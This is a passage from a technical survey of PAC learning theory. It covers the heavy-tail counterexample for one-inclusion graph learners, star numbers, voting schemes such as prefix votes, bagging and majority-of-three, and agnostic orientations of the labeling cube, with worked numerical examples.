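Like the parity learners from the discussion of 1967, this learner uses a sum over the training sample to choose its predictor. The parity learners take the sum modulo 2, so holding out different points often leaves the same sum, and many of the held-out predictions can be wrong at once. This learner takes the sum modulo 2n+1, so holding out different points always leaves different remainders, and at most one of the n+1 rounds can trigger the bad predictor. The larger modulus makes bad samples rarer, but the leave-one-out error barely reflects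 them.

### Star sets

The construction works in any class that contains large copies of the star graph. A set of m points is a *star set* if the class contains rules f₀, f₁, …, fₘ such that, on these points, each of f₁, …, fₘ differs from f₀ only at the point with the same index. In the one-inclusion graph of these points, f₀ then has one edge for every point, as the all-zero labeling did above. The *star number* of a class is the size of its largest star set, or infinity if its star sets can be arbitrarily large. *Localization of VC Classes* (Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke, 2016) points out that the star number is also the largest number of edges that can meet at a vertex of a one-inclusion graph of the class.

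Hanneke and Yang introduced the star number in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) and worked out several examples:

- Intervals on a line have an infinite star number. Let f₀ contain none of the chosen points, and let each fᵢ be a tiny interval around one of them.
- So do half-spaces in the plane. If the points lie on a circle, a straight line can cut off any one of them from the rest.
- Threshold rules, which predict 1 above some cutoff, have a star number of 2. Moving the cutoff past a distant point also changes the labels of all the points in between.
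- Intervals of width at least w within the range from 0 to 1 have a star number between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2. For w = 0.1, that is between 20 and 22.

A finite star number s rules out a heavy tail at large sample sizes, for any orientation of the edges. A one-inclusion rule can err at a point only if two rules that fit the training sample disagree there, since otherwise the visible labels leave only one possible vertex. The points where two such rules disagree form the *disagreement region*. When we hide one of n+1 points, it lies in this region exactly when the true labeling has an edge for it. The true labeling has at most s edges, so by the leave-one-out argument the region's expected probability is at most s/(n+1).

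*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) proved a high-probability version, in which the region has probability at most of order (s + log(1/δ))/n. For a learner that abstains exactly in this region, *Answer or Abstain* gives the explicit bound (6.33/n)(s + ln(2/δ)). For intervals of width at least 0.1, with n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.001, this is about 0.019. For the one-inclusion rule, Markov's inequality gives 0.2 at the same n and δ.

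The botanist's intervals have no minimum width, so they lack this protection. Suppose there are 198 possible temperatures, numbered 1 to 198, none of which allows germination, and the botanist tests 99 seeds at randomly chosen temperatures. Intervals have VC dimension 2, so the rule may make two mistakes on each set of 100 temperatures and can use two remainders modulo 199. On at least 2 in 199 samples, just over 1%, it predicts germination at every untried temperature, and its risk is at least 1/2. The leave-one-out error on such a sample is at most 2/99. On the same data, the smallest-interval learner would correctly predict no germination at any temperature.

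The bad rule for intervals also satisfies the exact out-degree limit of 2. We start with the orientation of the smallest-interval learner, in which every edge points toward the labeling with fewer 1s, and reverse at most two edges at the all-zero labeling so that they point away from it. That labeling had no outgoing edges before, so it now has at most two, and no other vertex gains an outgoing edge.

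### The theorem for other failure probabilities

The remainder rule has a large risk with probability about 1/n. The full theorem also covers less extreme failures. Aden-Ali and colleagues call a one-inclusion rule *valid* if its out-degrees never exceed a constant times d.

Take any class on a countable set that has finite VC dimension d and star sets of every size. There are absolute constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ such that for every n and every δ between c₁d/n and c₂, some valid one-inclusion rule has

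R(S) ≥ c₃·d/(nδ) with probability at least δ,

for some distribution and some true rule in the class. Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of the same order, so for these rules nobody can improve it by more than a constant factor.

The December 2022 preprint by Aden-Ali and colleagues states this theorem "with probability at least 1 − δ", which cannot be right. When δ is small, a risk of order d/(nδ) on almost every sample would make the expected risk much larger than d/n and contradict the leave-one-out argument. The preprint's proof shows that the risk is this large with probability at least δ, and the 2023 conference version states the theorem that way.

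When δ is larger than 1/n, we need more bad training sets, each with fewer mistakes. The proof combines several remainders with a random choice.

1. Take a star set of 2n points, numbered from 1 to 2n, with the uniform distribution. Let the center f₀ be the true rule, and rename the labels so that f₀ is 0 on all of them. Suppose the sample contains k different points.
2. Pick the 4⌈δn⌉ most common remainders among the training sets of size k. Call the training sets with these remainders *candidates*. They make up at least 4δ/3 of all training sets of this size.
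3. By the unique-neighbor property, a set T of k+1 points contains at most one candidate for each remainder, so at most 4⌈δn⌉ in total. The rule may be wrong for only d of them. Choose these d at random, or take all the candidates if there are fewer.
4. A candidate has at least n unseen points, and at each one it wins a mistake with probability at least d/(6δn). It therefore has at least d/(6δ) mistakes on average. The choices for different sets T are independent, so by Chebyshev's inequality it has at least d/(8δ) mistakes with probability at least 3/4.
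5. Some outcome of the random choices must then give at least three quarters of the candidates d/(8δ) mistakes or more. Each mistake adds 1/(2n) to the risk, which is therefore at least d/(16nδ). These candidates make up at least (3/4)·(4δ/3) = δ of the training sets.

Random choices failed earlier because each graph has only one mistake, which could be assigned to any of n + 1 training sets. Here the remainders first narrow the candidates to about 4δn, so each candidate is assigned a mistake more often.

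The last step is to orient the graphs. For each T, the proof starts from any orientation with out-degrees of at most d. At f₀, it points the edges for the chosen mistakes outward and all the others inward. The out-degree of f₀ is then at most d, and every other vertex gains at most one outgoing edge, so no out-degree exceeds d+1. The expected risk is still at most (d+1)/(n+1) for every distribution. For some classes, such as the rules that are 1 on at most d points, the out-degree limit stays at d.

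With d = 10, a million examples and δ = 0.001, the theorem gives a risk of at least 0.0006 on one sample in a thousand. The optimal order is 0.000017, about 37 times smaller, and the Markov upper bound is 0.011. The gap between the theorem's lower bound and the Markov upper bound comes from the constants in the proof and does not grow as n increases or δ shrinks.

### Bounded loss and the 1974 question

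Concentration inequalities give a light tail only when no single example has much influence on the result, so a bounded loss alone does not guarantee one. In the remainder rule, replacing any training point with an unseen one changes the remainder, which switches the predictions at all the unseen points together. On a bad sample, this moves the risk from 1/2 to 0. Applying McDiarmid's inequality therefore requires allowing a change of at least 1/2 for each of the n examples. The resulting deviation is of order √n, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1.

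The 1974 question, in its every-sample reading, therefore has a negative answer, even for a method whose expected risk is optimal. Low average sensitivity does not help either. Deleting a training example can change the loss on a fresh example only if the predictor is wrong there before or after the deletion. In the realizable setting, the hypothesis stability β of any learner is therefore at most the sum of its expected risks at sample sizes n and n−1. For a one-inclusion rule with out-degrees of at most d, this bound is about 2d/n. The remainder rule is thus highly stable on average, but it has no small set of kept points, because every training point affects the sum.

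It is less clear whether the remainder rule counts as one of the *practically interesting* algorithms that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had in mind. The one-inclusion graph algorithm had been the leading candidate for an optimal learner for years, but no one would choose its orientations by adding up the numbers of the training points. As in the regression example, the distribution also depends on n and δ, although a single rule can be bad at every sample size. To build such a rule for the class of rules that are 1 on at most one point, we can reserve a separate block of 2n points for each n and use the remainder rule inside each block.

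Other orientations of the same graphs work well. If every edge at the all-zero labeling points inward, the learner predicts 1 only at a point it has already seen with label 1. It can err only if the true rule is 1 at a single point of probability p and the sample misses that point. The sample misses it with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so the learner's risk is at most log(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1−δ. This is the closure algorithm for that class. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that some intersection-closed classes have both an optimal one-inclusion rule and one with a Markov tail.

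The refutation therefore leaves open the weaker form of Warmuth's conjecture, that each class has *some* choice of orientations with the optimal rate. A proof would need to use more than the out-degrees, since good and bad orientations can have the same out-degree limit. The usual existence proofs, by network flow or Hall's theorem, show only that some orientation stays within that limit.

### Which later methods inherit the problem

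Many later methods extend the one-inclusion graph and keep its criterion for choosing an orientation. For problems with more than two labels, the algorithm in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) picks an orientation with the smallest possible maximum out-degree. On the class of rules that are 1 on at most one point, the remainder rule meets this criterion, because its maximum out-degree is 1 and no orientation of a graph with edges can have a lower maximum. The algorithm's definition therefore allows it to choose the remainder rule, which has the heavy tail.

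In *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) built a global version of the graph for classifiers that must withstand an adversary who alters the test inputs. If the adversary cannot alter anything, the task is ordinary classification, so an out-degree limit alone cannot guarantee a light tail for this method either. Aden-Ali and colleagues also list extensions to real-valued regression, noisy labels and rules that output a short list of labels, and say their lower bound has implications for some of these settings.

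The expected risk bounds for all these methods remain correct. So do the high-probability bounds obtained by repeated training, which have an extra factor of log(1/δ). *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) describes this conversion from expected to high-probability bounds for any learner with a small leave-one-out error in the realizable setting. In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability* (2022), Attias, Hanneke and Mansour quote a guarantee of this form for one-inclusion learning when rules may be undefined at some points. With d = 10 and δ = 0.001, the extra factor raises the number of examples to about four times the optimal order.

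More recent work avoids both the heavy tail and the extra factor by combining several one-inclusion predictors. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, Pabbaraju (2026) proved a conjecture of Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz by showing that the density of the multiclass graph is at most the *DS dimension*, the counterpart of the VC dimension for many labels. This alone bounds only the expected risk of a one-inclusion rule. To get the high-probability bound, Pabbaraju takes a majority vote over one-inclusion predictors trained on increasingly long initial parts of the sample. Aden-Ali and colleagues had introduced this method within months of their counterexample.

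## Averaging repairs the tail, 2023 to 2026

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth described a way to control heavy tails long before anyone knew that the one-inclusion graph algorithm could have one. They split the sample into separate parts, trained a predictor on each, and kept the one that did best on held-out examples. Researchers now call this *confidence boosting*. Its bound has an extra factor of log(1/δ), which Aden-Ali and colleagues removed in 2023 by having the predictors vote instead of selecting one.

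### Selecting the best of several runs

Suppose the learner splits half of the sample into k parts of n/(2k) examples each, trains a one-inclusion predictor on each part, and keeps the other half of the sample for testing. By the leave-one-out bound, each predictor has expected risk at most 2kd/n. By Markov's inequality, a given predictor's risk exceeds 4kd/n with probability at most 1/2. The parts are independent, so all k predictors exceed 4kd/n with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Ten parts bring this probability below δ = 0.001.

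But each of the ten predictors is trained on only a twentieth of the sample, so the logarithm multiplies d in the resulting bound, which Aden-Ali and colleagues give as order (d/n)·log(1/δ). For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, ignoring constants, this is 0.0069, compared with 0.0017 for the optimal order.

Confidence boosting also depends on a realizable setting and a bounded loss. With noisy labels, as in regression, Markov's inequality does not apply to the excess risk of an improper learner. Noise also makes it harder to select the best predictor from test data. In the realizable setting, 5,000 test examples easily separate a risk of 0.01 from a risk of 0.04, because the first predictor makes about 50 mistakes and the second about 200. If the best possible risk is 0.3, each test error fluctuates by about 0.0065, which can hide small differences in risk between predictors. With an unbounded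 loss, a single test example can determine which predictor is selected.

### Voting over growing prefixes

The 2023 method trains the one-inclusion rule on the first n/4 examples, then on the first n/4 + 1, and so on up to the first n − 1. It takes a majority vote of the resulting predictors. With 10,000 examples there are 7,500 of them, each trained on at least a quarter of the sample. With probability at least 1−δ, the vote has risk at most

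9.64·(d + log(2/δ))/n.

This is 0.017 at the values above. The theorem also applies to any symmetric learner that makes at most M leave-one-out mistakes on every sample, with M replacing d.

To prove it, we test each predictor on the next example, the first one it has not seen, and count the mistakes. We analyze this count twice, once from the end of the sample and once from the beginning.

1. *Backward.* Fix the n examples and treat their order as random. Suppose we know which examples come after position t+1, but not how the first t+1 are arranged. Each of those t+1 examples is equally likely to be in position t+1, and the learner errs on at most M of them when it trains on the rest. So the chance of a mistake at this step is at most M/(t+1), whatever happened at later positions.
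2. Adding up these chances from t = n/4 to n−1 gives at most M·log 4, or about 1.39M. For M = 10, we expect at most 14 mistakes in 7,500 tests.
3. Since the limit in step 1 holds whatever the later steps revealed, the total has a tail like that of a sum of independent coin tosses. Markov's inequality, applied to an exponential of the total, shows that the count exceeds 1.55·M·log 4 + 1.22·log(2/δ) with probability at most δ/2. For M = 10 and δ = 0.001, that allows 30 mistakes.
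4. *Forward.* Now read the sample in its usual order. Given the first t examples, the chance of a mistake on the next one is exactly the risk of the predictor trained on them. A similar inequality then limits the sum of all the risks to 1.44 times the number of mistakes plus 1.85·log(2/δ), again with probability at least 1−δ/2.
5. Dividing by the number of predictors shows that their average risk is at most 4.82·(M + log(2/δ))/n.
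6. The vote is wrong at a point only if at least half of the predictors are wrong there. Its risk is therefore at most twice the average risk.

(The published proof uses log 4 + 1/2 in step 2, which would raise the constant 4.82 to about 5.6. The sum is in fact at most log 4, so the stated constant is correct.)

Step 1 relies on symmetry. Whether the learner errs on example t+1 depends on which examples came before it but not on their order, so the mistakes already counted give no information about the order still hidden. Step 2 relies on leaving out the first quarter of the examples, because testing from the first example would raise the bound on the expected number of mistakes from 14 to about 79 and make it grow like d·log n.

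The remainder rule from the counterexample shows why rare bad training sets do little harm to the vote. Suppose there are 10,000 distinct training points with numbers up to 20,000, and each prefix length has its own remainder modulo 20,001. A prefix of a given length is bad with probability about 1/20,001, so the 7,500 prefixes contain about 0.4 bad ones on average. Bad prefixes also do not come in long runs, because after a bad prefix only one possible next point makes the next prefix bad too. The vote would be wrong only if about 3,750 prefixes were bad on the same sample.

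The backward argument extends this to every orientation with small out-degrees. If many prefixes of one sample gave predictors with high risk, those predictors would make many mistakes on the next examples, which is unlikely by step 3.

Both main ideas date from the late 1980s. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth noticed in 1988 that the one-inclusion algorithm makes only about d mistakes on average over the second half of a random sequence. A year later, Littlestone showed how to convert a learner that makes at most M mistakes on *any* sequence into a predictor with risk of order (M + log(1/δ))/n. No such M exists even for simple classes such as threshold rules, because an adversary can keep placing the next point in the middle of the remaining gap and contradict every prediction. Aden-Ali and colleagues combined the two ideas by letting the number of mistakes depend on the random sample.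 Wu and colleagues had used a similar backward argument in 2022 to show that the one-inclusion algorithm makes at most order d·log n + log(1/δ) mistakes over a whole sequence with high probability.

### Where uniform convergence fails

The standard analysis of empirical risk minimizers relies on *uniform convergence*, which means the training errors of all rules in the class are close to their risks at the same time. The prefix vote does not need this property, so it also works for problems where a rule can fit the sample perfectly and still be wrong almost everywhere.

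Classification with very many labels can be such a problem. Suppose a domain has a million points, and each set A of these points has a rule that gives points in A the label "A" and all other points the label 0. Let the true rule be the one for the empty set, so every label is 0. After 10,000 examples, an empirical risk minimizer may choose the rule for the set of all points it has not seen. This rule makes no training errors, but its risk is about 0.99.

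A better learner predicts 0 until some label identifies a set, and then follows the rule for that set. It errs on a hidden example only if no other example's label identifies a set, so it makes at most one leave-one-out mistake on any sample. With M = 1 and δ = 0.001, the prefix vote has risk at most 0.0083, regardless of the number of labels.

For general multiclass problems, M is the density of the one-inclusion graph, rounded up. Pabbaraju proved that M is at most the DS dimension D, so the vote needs on the order of (D + log(1/δ))/ε examples to reach risk ε, which is optimal. Ignoring logarithmic factors, earlier guarantees grew like D^1.5, which is ten times as large as D when D = 100.

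The vote's risk can be a larger multiple of the average risk if each predictor may output a list of ℓ labels. The true label can appear on almost ℓ/(ℓ+1) of the lists and still miss the final top ℓ, so the factor of two becomes ℓ+1. Pabbaraju removes this factor by drawing predictors at random and selecting one on a held-out sample, as in confidence boosting. A predictor drawn at random from the prefixes has at most twice the average risk with probability at least 1/2, so about log(1/δ) draws very likely include a good one. This time selection does not multiply d by a logarithm, because every candidate has trained on a constant share of the sample. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses the same prefixes when a question has up to ℓ right answers. Votes for right answers can then split ℓ ways, which again gives a factor of ℓ+1.

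*Partial* rules are undefined at some points, and the data never fall where the true rule is undefined. An example is a linear separator that is undefined within a certain distance of its boundary. To predict, the learner deletes every labeling with an undefined entry from the one-inclusion graph. The remaining graph has density at most d, so the bound for ordinary classes holds unchanged. This settled a question from Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran.

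The theorem also applies directly to the maximum-margin separator, which is symmetric and makes at most (r/γ)² leave-one-out mistakes. If (r/γ)² = 25, a vote over the separators trained on prefixes of 10,000 examples has risk at most 0.032 on 99.9% of samples, in any dimension. The vote has the tail that Vapnik and Chervonenkis wanted for their margin bound, but the theorem does not cover the single separator trained on all the data.

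In regression with labels between 0 and 1 and absolute error, the learner averages its predictions instead of voting, so the factor of two disappears. When some function in the class fits the data exactly, the risk is at most

4.82·(γ + V(γ)/n + log(2e/δ)/n)

for any chosen γ between 0 and 1. Here V(γ) is the size of the largest set of points at which the class can take values at least γ above or at least γ below one common level, in every combination. The more familiar *fat-shattering dimension* allows a different level at each point and can be much larger. For monotone functions on an interval, V(γ) is at most 2 however small γ is, because no monotone function is high, then low, then high again. The fat-shattering dimension grows like 1/γ. Letting γ shrink to zero, the bound for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.001 is 0.0051 and falls like 1/n. The standard uniform convergence bound falls only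 like 1/√n.

### Votes of empirical risk minimizers

For ordinary binary classes, a majority vote can be optimal even if its members are not. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) describes Hanneke's 2015 learner, bagging and the majority of three as versions of one scheme, which trains an empirical risk minimizer on each of several subsamples and takes a majority vote. The versions differ in the number of subsamples and how much they overlap.

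All three rely on an observation that Simon used in 2015. Let h be a predictor with risk 0.007, roughly the standard bound for d = 10 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants. Let g be a rule that fits another 10,000 examples, drawn independently of h. About 70 of those examples fall where h is wrong, and g is right on all of them. Within that region, g's risk is therefore about (10/70)·log(70/10), or 0.28. The probability that both are wrong is about 0.28 × 0.007, or 0.002, much less than the risk of either. The factor log(n/d) in the standard bound has become roughly log log(n/d).

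Hanneke removed this remaining factor by induction in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*. The learner cuts the sample into quarters S₀, S₁, S₂ and S₃ and starts three groups of subsamples, each including two of S₁, S₂ and S₃ in full and omitting the other. It then divides S₀ in the same way, and continues until fewer than four examples remain. With 10,000 examples, this produces 2,187 subsamples of 6,667 examples each.

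Suppose the full vote is wrong at some point. Then at least one group has a wrong majority there, and at least a quarter of the predictors in the other two groups are wrong. If we pick a group at random and then a random predictor from the other two, the group's majority vote and the predictor are both wrong at that point with probability at least 1/12. The risk of the full vote is therefore at most 12 times the average probability of such a joint mistake.

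Simon's observation limits that probability. The quarter that group i omits is independent of group i's majority vote, and every predictor in the other groups fits that quarter. By the induction hypothesis, each group's majority vote has risk of the optimal order, but four times too large. The logarithm is now of a constant, so the induction goes through with a large enough constant, which is 1,800 in Hanneke's proof.

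Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, showed that this careful design is unnecessary. Bagging draws each subsample at random, with replacement. Larsen's theorem requires 18·log(2n/δ) subsamples, each of any size between 0.02n and n. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, this is 303 subsamples.

A few dozen random subsamples together contain nearly every example, which leaves no independent data for testing, so Hanneke's induction does not apply directly. Larsen first compares the vote with an imaginary vote over all possible subsamples. At any point where more than two thirds of all possible subsamples lead to the right answer, a majority of 303 random ones almost always does too. The proof then sorts the possible subsamples into overlapping groups, which share and omit examples in a pattern like that of Hanneke's learner. If a third of all subsamples lead to a mistake at some point,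 then in a constant fraction of the groups, at least a twelfth of the members also lead to a mistake there. A strengthened form of Hanneke's analysis shows that such points are rare.

### Three are enough

A majority vote of two predictors is undefined when they disagree, so three is the smallest useful number. In *Majority-of-Three*, Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) split the sample into three equal parts, trained the same empirical risk minimizer on each, and took the majority vote. They proved that the expected risk of this vote is of order d/n.

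In their proof, p(x) is the probability that a predictor trained on one random part is wrong at x. Two predictors trained on separate parts are independent, so they are both wrong at x with probability p(x)². Consider the region where p(x) is about 2⁻ⁱ. If this region were too likely, each part would contain many examples from it, and uniform convergence would force the error there below 2⁻ⁱ. The probability of the region is therefore at most of order d·i·2ⁱ/n. Multiplying by p(x)² gives d·i·2⁻ⁱ/n, and the sum over all i is of order d/n. For a single predictor, the factor would be p(x) instead of p(x)², and the terms would not shrink as i grows.

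The effect appears in the earlier example with 1,600 equally likely points, 10,000 examples and true labels that are all 0. An empirical risk minimizer that predicts 1 on the lowest-numbered point it has not seen has an expected risk of about 0.0006. If we train it on three separate thirds of the sample and take a majority vote, the vote is wrong only when at least two of the predictors pick the same point. This happens on about 19% of samples, so the expected risk is about 0.00012, close to d/n.

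The high-probability bound in the 2024 paper still multiplied d/n by an extra factor, log log of the smaller of n/d and 1/δ. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues conjectured that a better proof would remove it. Simon had proposed a similar vote among predictors trained on the first third, the first two thirds and the whole sample, and for that vote the factor cannot be removed. A badly chosen empirical risk minimizer can take the first half of its sample, find where a predictor trained on that half would be wrong, and repeat those mistakes wherever the second half does not contradict them. The first two predictors then share enough mistakes to keep the vote's risk at order (d/n)·log log(n/d) on at least two thirds of samples.

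In June 2026, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture for separate thirds in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*. Let W be the probability that two of the three predictors are both wrong at a fresh point. W depends on their training parts, which have m = n/3 examples each. A bound on the mean of W would give only a Markov tail, so the proof bounds the mean of W^q, where q is log(1/δ) rounded up.

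1. Given the two training parts, W^q is the probability that both predictors are wrong at all of q fresh points. If we instead hold the q points fixed and let the parts vary, this probability is p², where p is the chance that one predictor is wrong at all q points. The mean of W^q is therefore the mean of p². This is the squaring from 2024, now applied to q points at once.
2. Write p as a product of the chance of an error at the first point, the chance of an error at the second given an error at the first, and so on.
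3. Suppose errors at all the earlier points have probability p′. Let G be the set of points where the chance of a further error, given those errors, is above a. With probability at least ap′/2, the predictor is then wrong on more than a share a/2 of G. But it is right on every training point in G, and uniform convergence makes this combination very unlikely if G is large. The probability of G is therefore at most of order (d·log(e/a) + log(e/p′))/(am).
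4. Adding the points one at a time multiplies the bound by order (d+q)/m for each point. Rare combinations of errors have a large log(e/p′), but p′² is so small that they contribute little. The mean of W^q is at most (62,400·(d+q)/m)^q.
5. Markov's inequality for the q-th power of the vote's risk, which is at most the sum of W over the three pairs, now gives the optimal order.

The 2024 proof followed Simon where errors are common and studied the second predictor inside the first predictor's error region. That region can be larger than d/n by a factor of log(n/d), and the logarithm of this factor multiplied d. In step 3, conditioning on earlier errors only adds log(e/p′), which does not multiply d. Rawal first found a longer proof, and the two reached this version while exploring alternatives with GPT-5.5 Pro.

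### Cost and constants

The table compares the learners for d = 10 and δ = 0.001. The second and third columns are for 10,000 examples. The last column gives the sample size at which each published bound, including its constants, falls to a risk of 0.1.

| Learner | Predictors in the vote | Training examples for each | Sample size for risk 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single empirical risk minimizer | 1 | 10,000 | 2,300 |
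| One-inclusion predictors on prefixes | 7,500 | 2,500 to 9,999 | 1,700 |
| Hanneke's learner | 2,187 | 6,667 | 360,000 |
| Bagging | 303 | 200 to 10,000 | constant unspecified |
| Majority of three | 3 | 3,333 | 1.7 billion |

With about 310 examples or more, the prefix vote has a smaller bound than a single empirical risk minimizer. Hanneke's bound becomes smaller than the single minimizer's only at sample sizes with more than 500 digits, and the bound for the majority of three only at sizes with more than two million digits. These figures reflect how loose the proofs are. In the example with 1,600 points, the majority of three already has a fifth of the single minimizer's expected risk at 10,000 examples.

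Ranking the methods by computing time nearly reverses the order. The majority of three trains the learner three times, each on a third of the data. The prefix vote needs thousands of one-inclusion graphs for every prediction, and each graph can be far too large to write down. The prefix vote is practical only with a simpler learner that has a small leave-one-out bound, such as the smallest-interval rule. Even then it is not always the best choice. For that rule with 100 seeds, the prefix bound is 0.55 on 95% of samples, while the block bound for learners with few kept points is about 0.12 without any vote.

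*Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (Høgsgaard, 2025) combines subsampling with boosting so that each call to the empirical risk minimizer uses only 550d examples, however large the sample, instead of a constant share of the data. The number of calls grows as log² n. On one distribution, bagging with the perceptron takes at least order n² steps on half of all samples, while Høgsgaard's learner takes about n·log² n.

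A vote over learners with optimal expected risk can also use far fewer than 7,500 voters. *The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) reaches the optimal guarantee with a randomized majority of five. Its proof bounds how much the predictor's losses reveal about which examples it trained on. The bound is of order d, with no log n factor. The same argument covers multiclass problems, with the DS dimension in place of d.

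## Noisy labels, 1998 to 2026

The voting methods of 2023 to 2026 reach the optimal rate when some rule in the class labels everything correctly. If instead 5% of the botanist's seeds are dead, even the true interval has risk 0.05. L* denotes the risk of the best rule in the class. A bound such as 2L* + d/n works well when L* = 0, but here it allows a risk of 0.10 however many seeds the botanist plants. A bound of this form guarantees that the excess risk shrinks to zero only if the factor on L* is exactly 1.

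As in regression, the leave-one-out argument compares the number of leave-one-out mistakes the learner makes on a list of n points with k, the number of mistakes the best rule for that list makes. If the learner makes only slightly more than k mistakes on every list, its expected excess risk is small.

### Orienting the whole cube

The one-inclusion graph contains only the labelings that some rule produces. With noise, the visible labels may match none of them, which leaves the learner without a prediction. Long (1998) dealt with this in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, a study of data whose distribution changes over time, by orienting the graph of all 2ⁿ labelings, which are the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Hiding a label then always leaves two candidates joined by an edge. The learner follows the edge's direction as before, so the number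 of leave-one-out mistakes on a labeling is still its out-degree.

The cube has n/2 times as many edges as corners, so the average out-degree is n/2 in any orientation. This matches the fact that no predictor can do better than chance on coin flips. The limit on the out-degree must therefore grow with k, the number of labels one would have to change to reach a labeling in the class.

Mathiasen and colleagues describe Long's result as a bound on the number of edges inside any set of labelings. By Hall's theorem, this bound yields an orientation with at most 15(k + d) mistakes on every labeling. The resulting bound on expected risk has the optimal order d/n when L* = 0, but at L* = 0.05 it exceeds 0.75, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

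Averaging over the cube shows how many extra mistakes a bound with a factor of 1 must allow. Labels are +1 or −1, and each point gets an independent fair random sign. A rule's score is the number of points where it agrees with the signs minus the number where it disagrees. The *Rademacher width* W is the expected value of the highest score in the class. It measures how well the class can fit noise, and for VC dimension d it is at most of order √(dn).

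On random labels, the best rule makes n/2 − W/2 mistakes on average, while the learner makes n/2. So on some labeling the learner makes at least W/2 more mistakes than the best rule. Dughmi, Kalayci and York (2024), in *Is Transductive Learning Equivalent to PAC Learning?*, proved that a learner can keep the number of extra mistakes to W/2 on every labeling, apart from rounding. They start from a set of labelings that forces the largest average number of extra mistakes, pick one point, and add the labelings obtained by flipping the label there. This never lowers the average. Repeating this at every point gives the set of all possible labelings, where the average is W/2.

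This gives an excess leave-one-out error of at most 16√(d/n), with the right factor on L*. But the bound allows on the order of √(dn) extra mistakes even on clean data. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, √(dn) is about 316, whereas the original one-inclusion graph algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes on clean data.

### Fitting a rule to a random half

In August 2026, Mathiasen and colleagues combined the two advantages. Their rule makes at most

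k + 120√(kd) + 7,202d

leave-one-out mistakes on every list. Without the constants, this is 581 for k = 500, d = 10 and n = 10,000. The bound based on the full width, also without constants, is 816.

An empirical risk minimizer can do much worse. Suppose the botanist plants 100 seeds at one temperature and 50 germinate. Any interval gives all 100 seeds the same prediction, so the best rule makes 50 mistakes. Hiding a germinated seed leaves 49 successes and 50 failures, so the minimizer predicts failure. Hiding a failed seed leaves 50 successes and 49 failures, so it predicts success. Both predictions are wrong, so the minimizer makes 100 leave-one-out mistakes.

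If we fit the rule to only a random subset of the visible seeds, including each with probability 1/2, the subset's majority is almost equally likely to go either way, and the expected number of mistakes falls to about 54.

The key lemma applies this idea to any class. Fix a labeling v for which the best rule makes k mistakes. Put each point into a set T with probability 1/2, and fit the rule with the fewest mistakes on T, breaking ties in a fixed order. The *weight* of point p at v is the probability that the fitted rule is wrong at p, given that p is outside T.

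1. Let v′ be the labeling that differs from v only at p. If p is outside T, both labelings lead to the same fitted rule, which is wrong at p for exactly one of them. The weights of p at v and v′ therefore add up to 1, so they divide the edge between its two ends.
2. Take any set D of points. Each point is outside T half of the time, so the total weight of D at v is twice the expected number of mistakes that the fitted rule makes on the part of D outside T.
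3. That number equals the mistakes on the part of D inside T, plus the difference between the two counts. On T, the fitted rule makes no more mistakes than the best rule for the whole list, which makes k/2 there on average. Doubling gives at most k.
4. The difference is at most the largest difference for any rule in the class. Since a coin flip decides whether each point is in T, twice the mean of this maximum is exactly W(D), the Rademacher width on the points in D.

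The total weight of D at v is therefore at most k + W(D), and W(D) is at most 60√(d|D|), where |D| is the number of points in D.

If D contains all n points, this again allows on the order of √(dn) extra mistakes. Using a smaller D for each labeling improves the bound. By Hall's theorem, an orientation within given out-degree limits exists if every set U of labelings contains at most as many edges as the sum of its members' limits. For a labeling in U with g neighbors in U, only those g directions count, so its share of the edges is at most k + 60√(dg).

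Suppose first that k and g are the same for every labeling in U. The number of edges per labeling is g/2, so g/2 ≤ k + 60√(dg). Therefore g is at most of order k + d, and 60√(dg) is then of order √(kd) + d, as required. When k and g vary across U, a weighted version of this calculation works because k changes by at most 1 along any edge.

Mathiasen and colleagues developed the lemma with help from OpenAI's models. They used GPT-5.5 Pro to study thresholds, intervals and classes of VC dimension 1, and GPT-5.6 Sol for rectangles, and these cases led them to the random half. They later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the statement of the lemma and hints for the remaining steps, but no hint for proving the lemma. In 11 of 16 runs, it outlined an essentially correct proof of the lemma and completed the rest.

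### Keeping the noise proportional to L*

The orientation gives a bound only on the expected risk, and the 2022 counterexample shows that the risk could still have a heavy tail. To control the tail, Mathiasen and colleagues first make the rule symmetric by shuffling and averaging, as described earlier. The prediction becomes a score s between −1 and 1, which represents predicting +1 with probability (1+s)/2. They then divide the sample into thirds of m examples each, train on every prefix of length m to 2m−1, and average the scores.

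The proof again tests each predictor on the next example and analyzes the results backward and forward. In the realizable case, the tail inequalities multiplied the number of mistakes by constants such as 1.44. With noise, those constants would multiply L*, so the proof tracks the difference Δ between the learner's loss and that of the best rule in the class, and allows only additive errors.

Dughmi and colleagues had done this with Azuma's inequality, which uses only the fact that Δ lies between −1 and 1. Azuma's inequality adds an error of order √(log(1/δ)/n), or 0.026 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001. But Δ can differ from zero only where the learner or the best rule incurs a loss, so its variance is at most the sum of their risks. When both risks are near L*, an inequality that uses this variance adds only about √(L*·log(1/δ)/n), or 0.006 for the same n and δ when L* = 0.05.

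### Choosing a threshold

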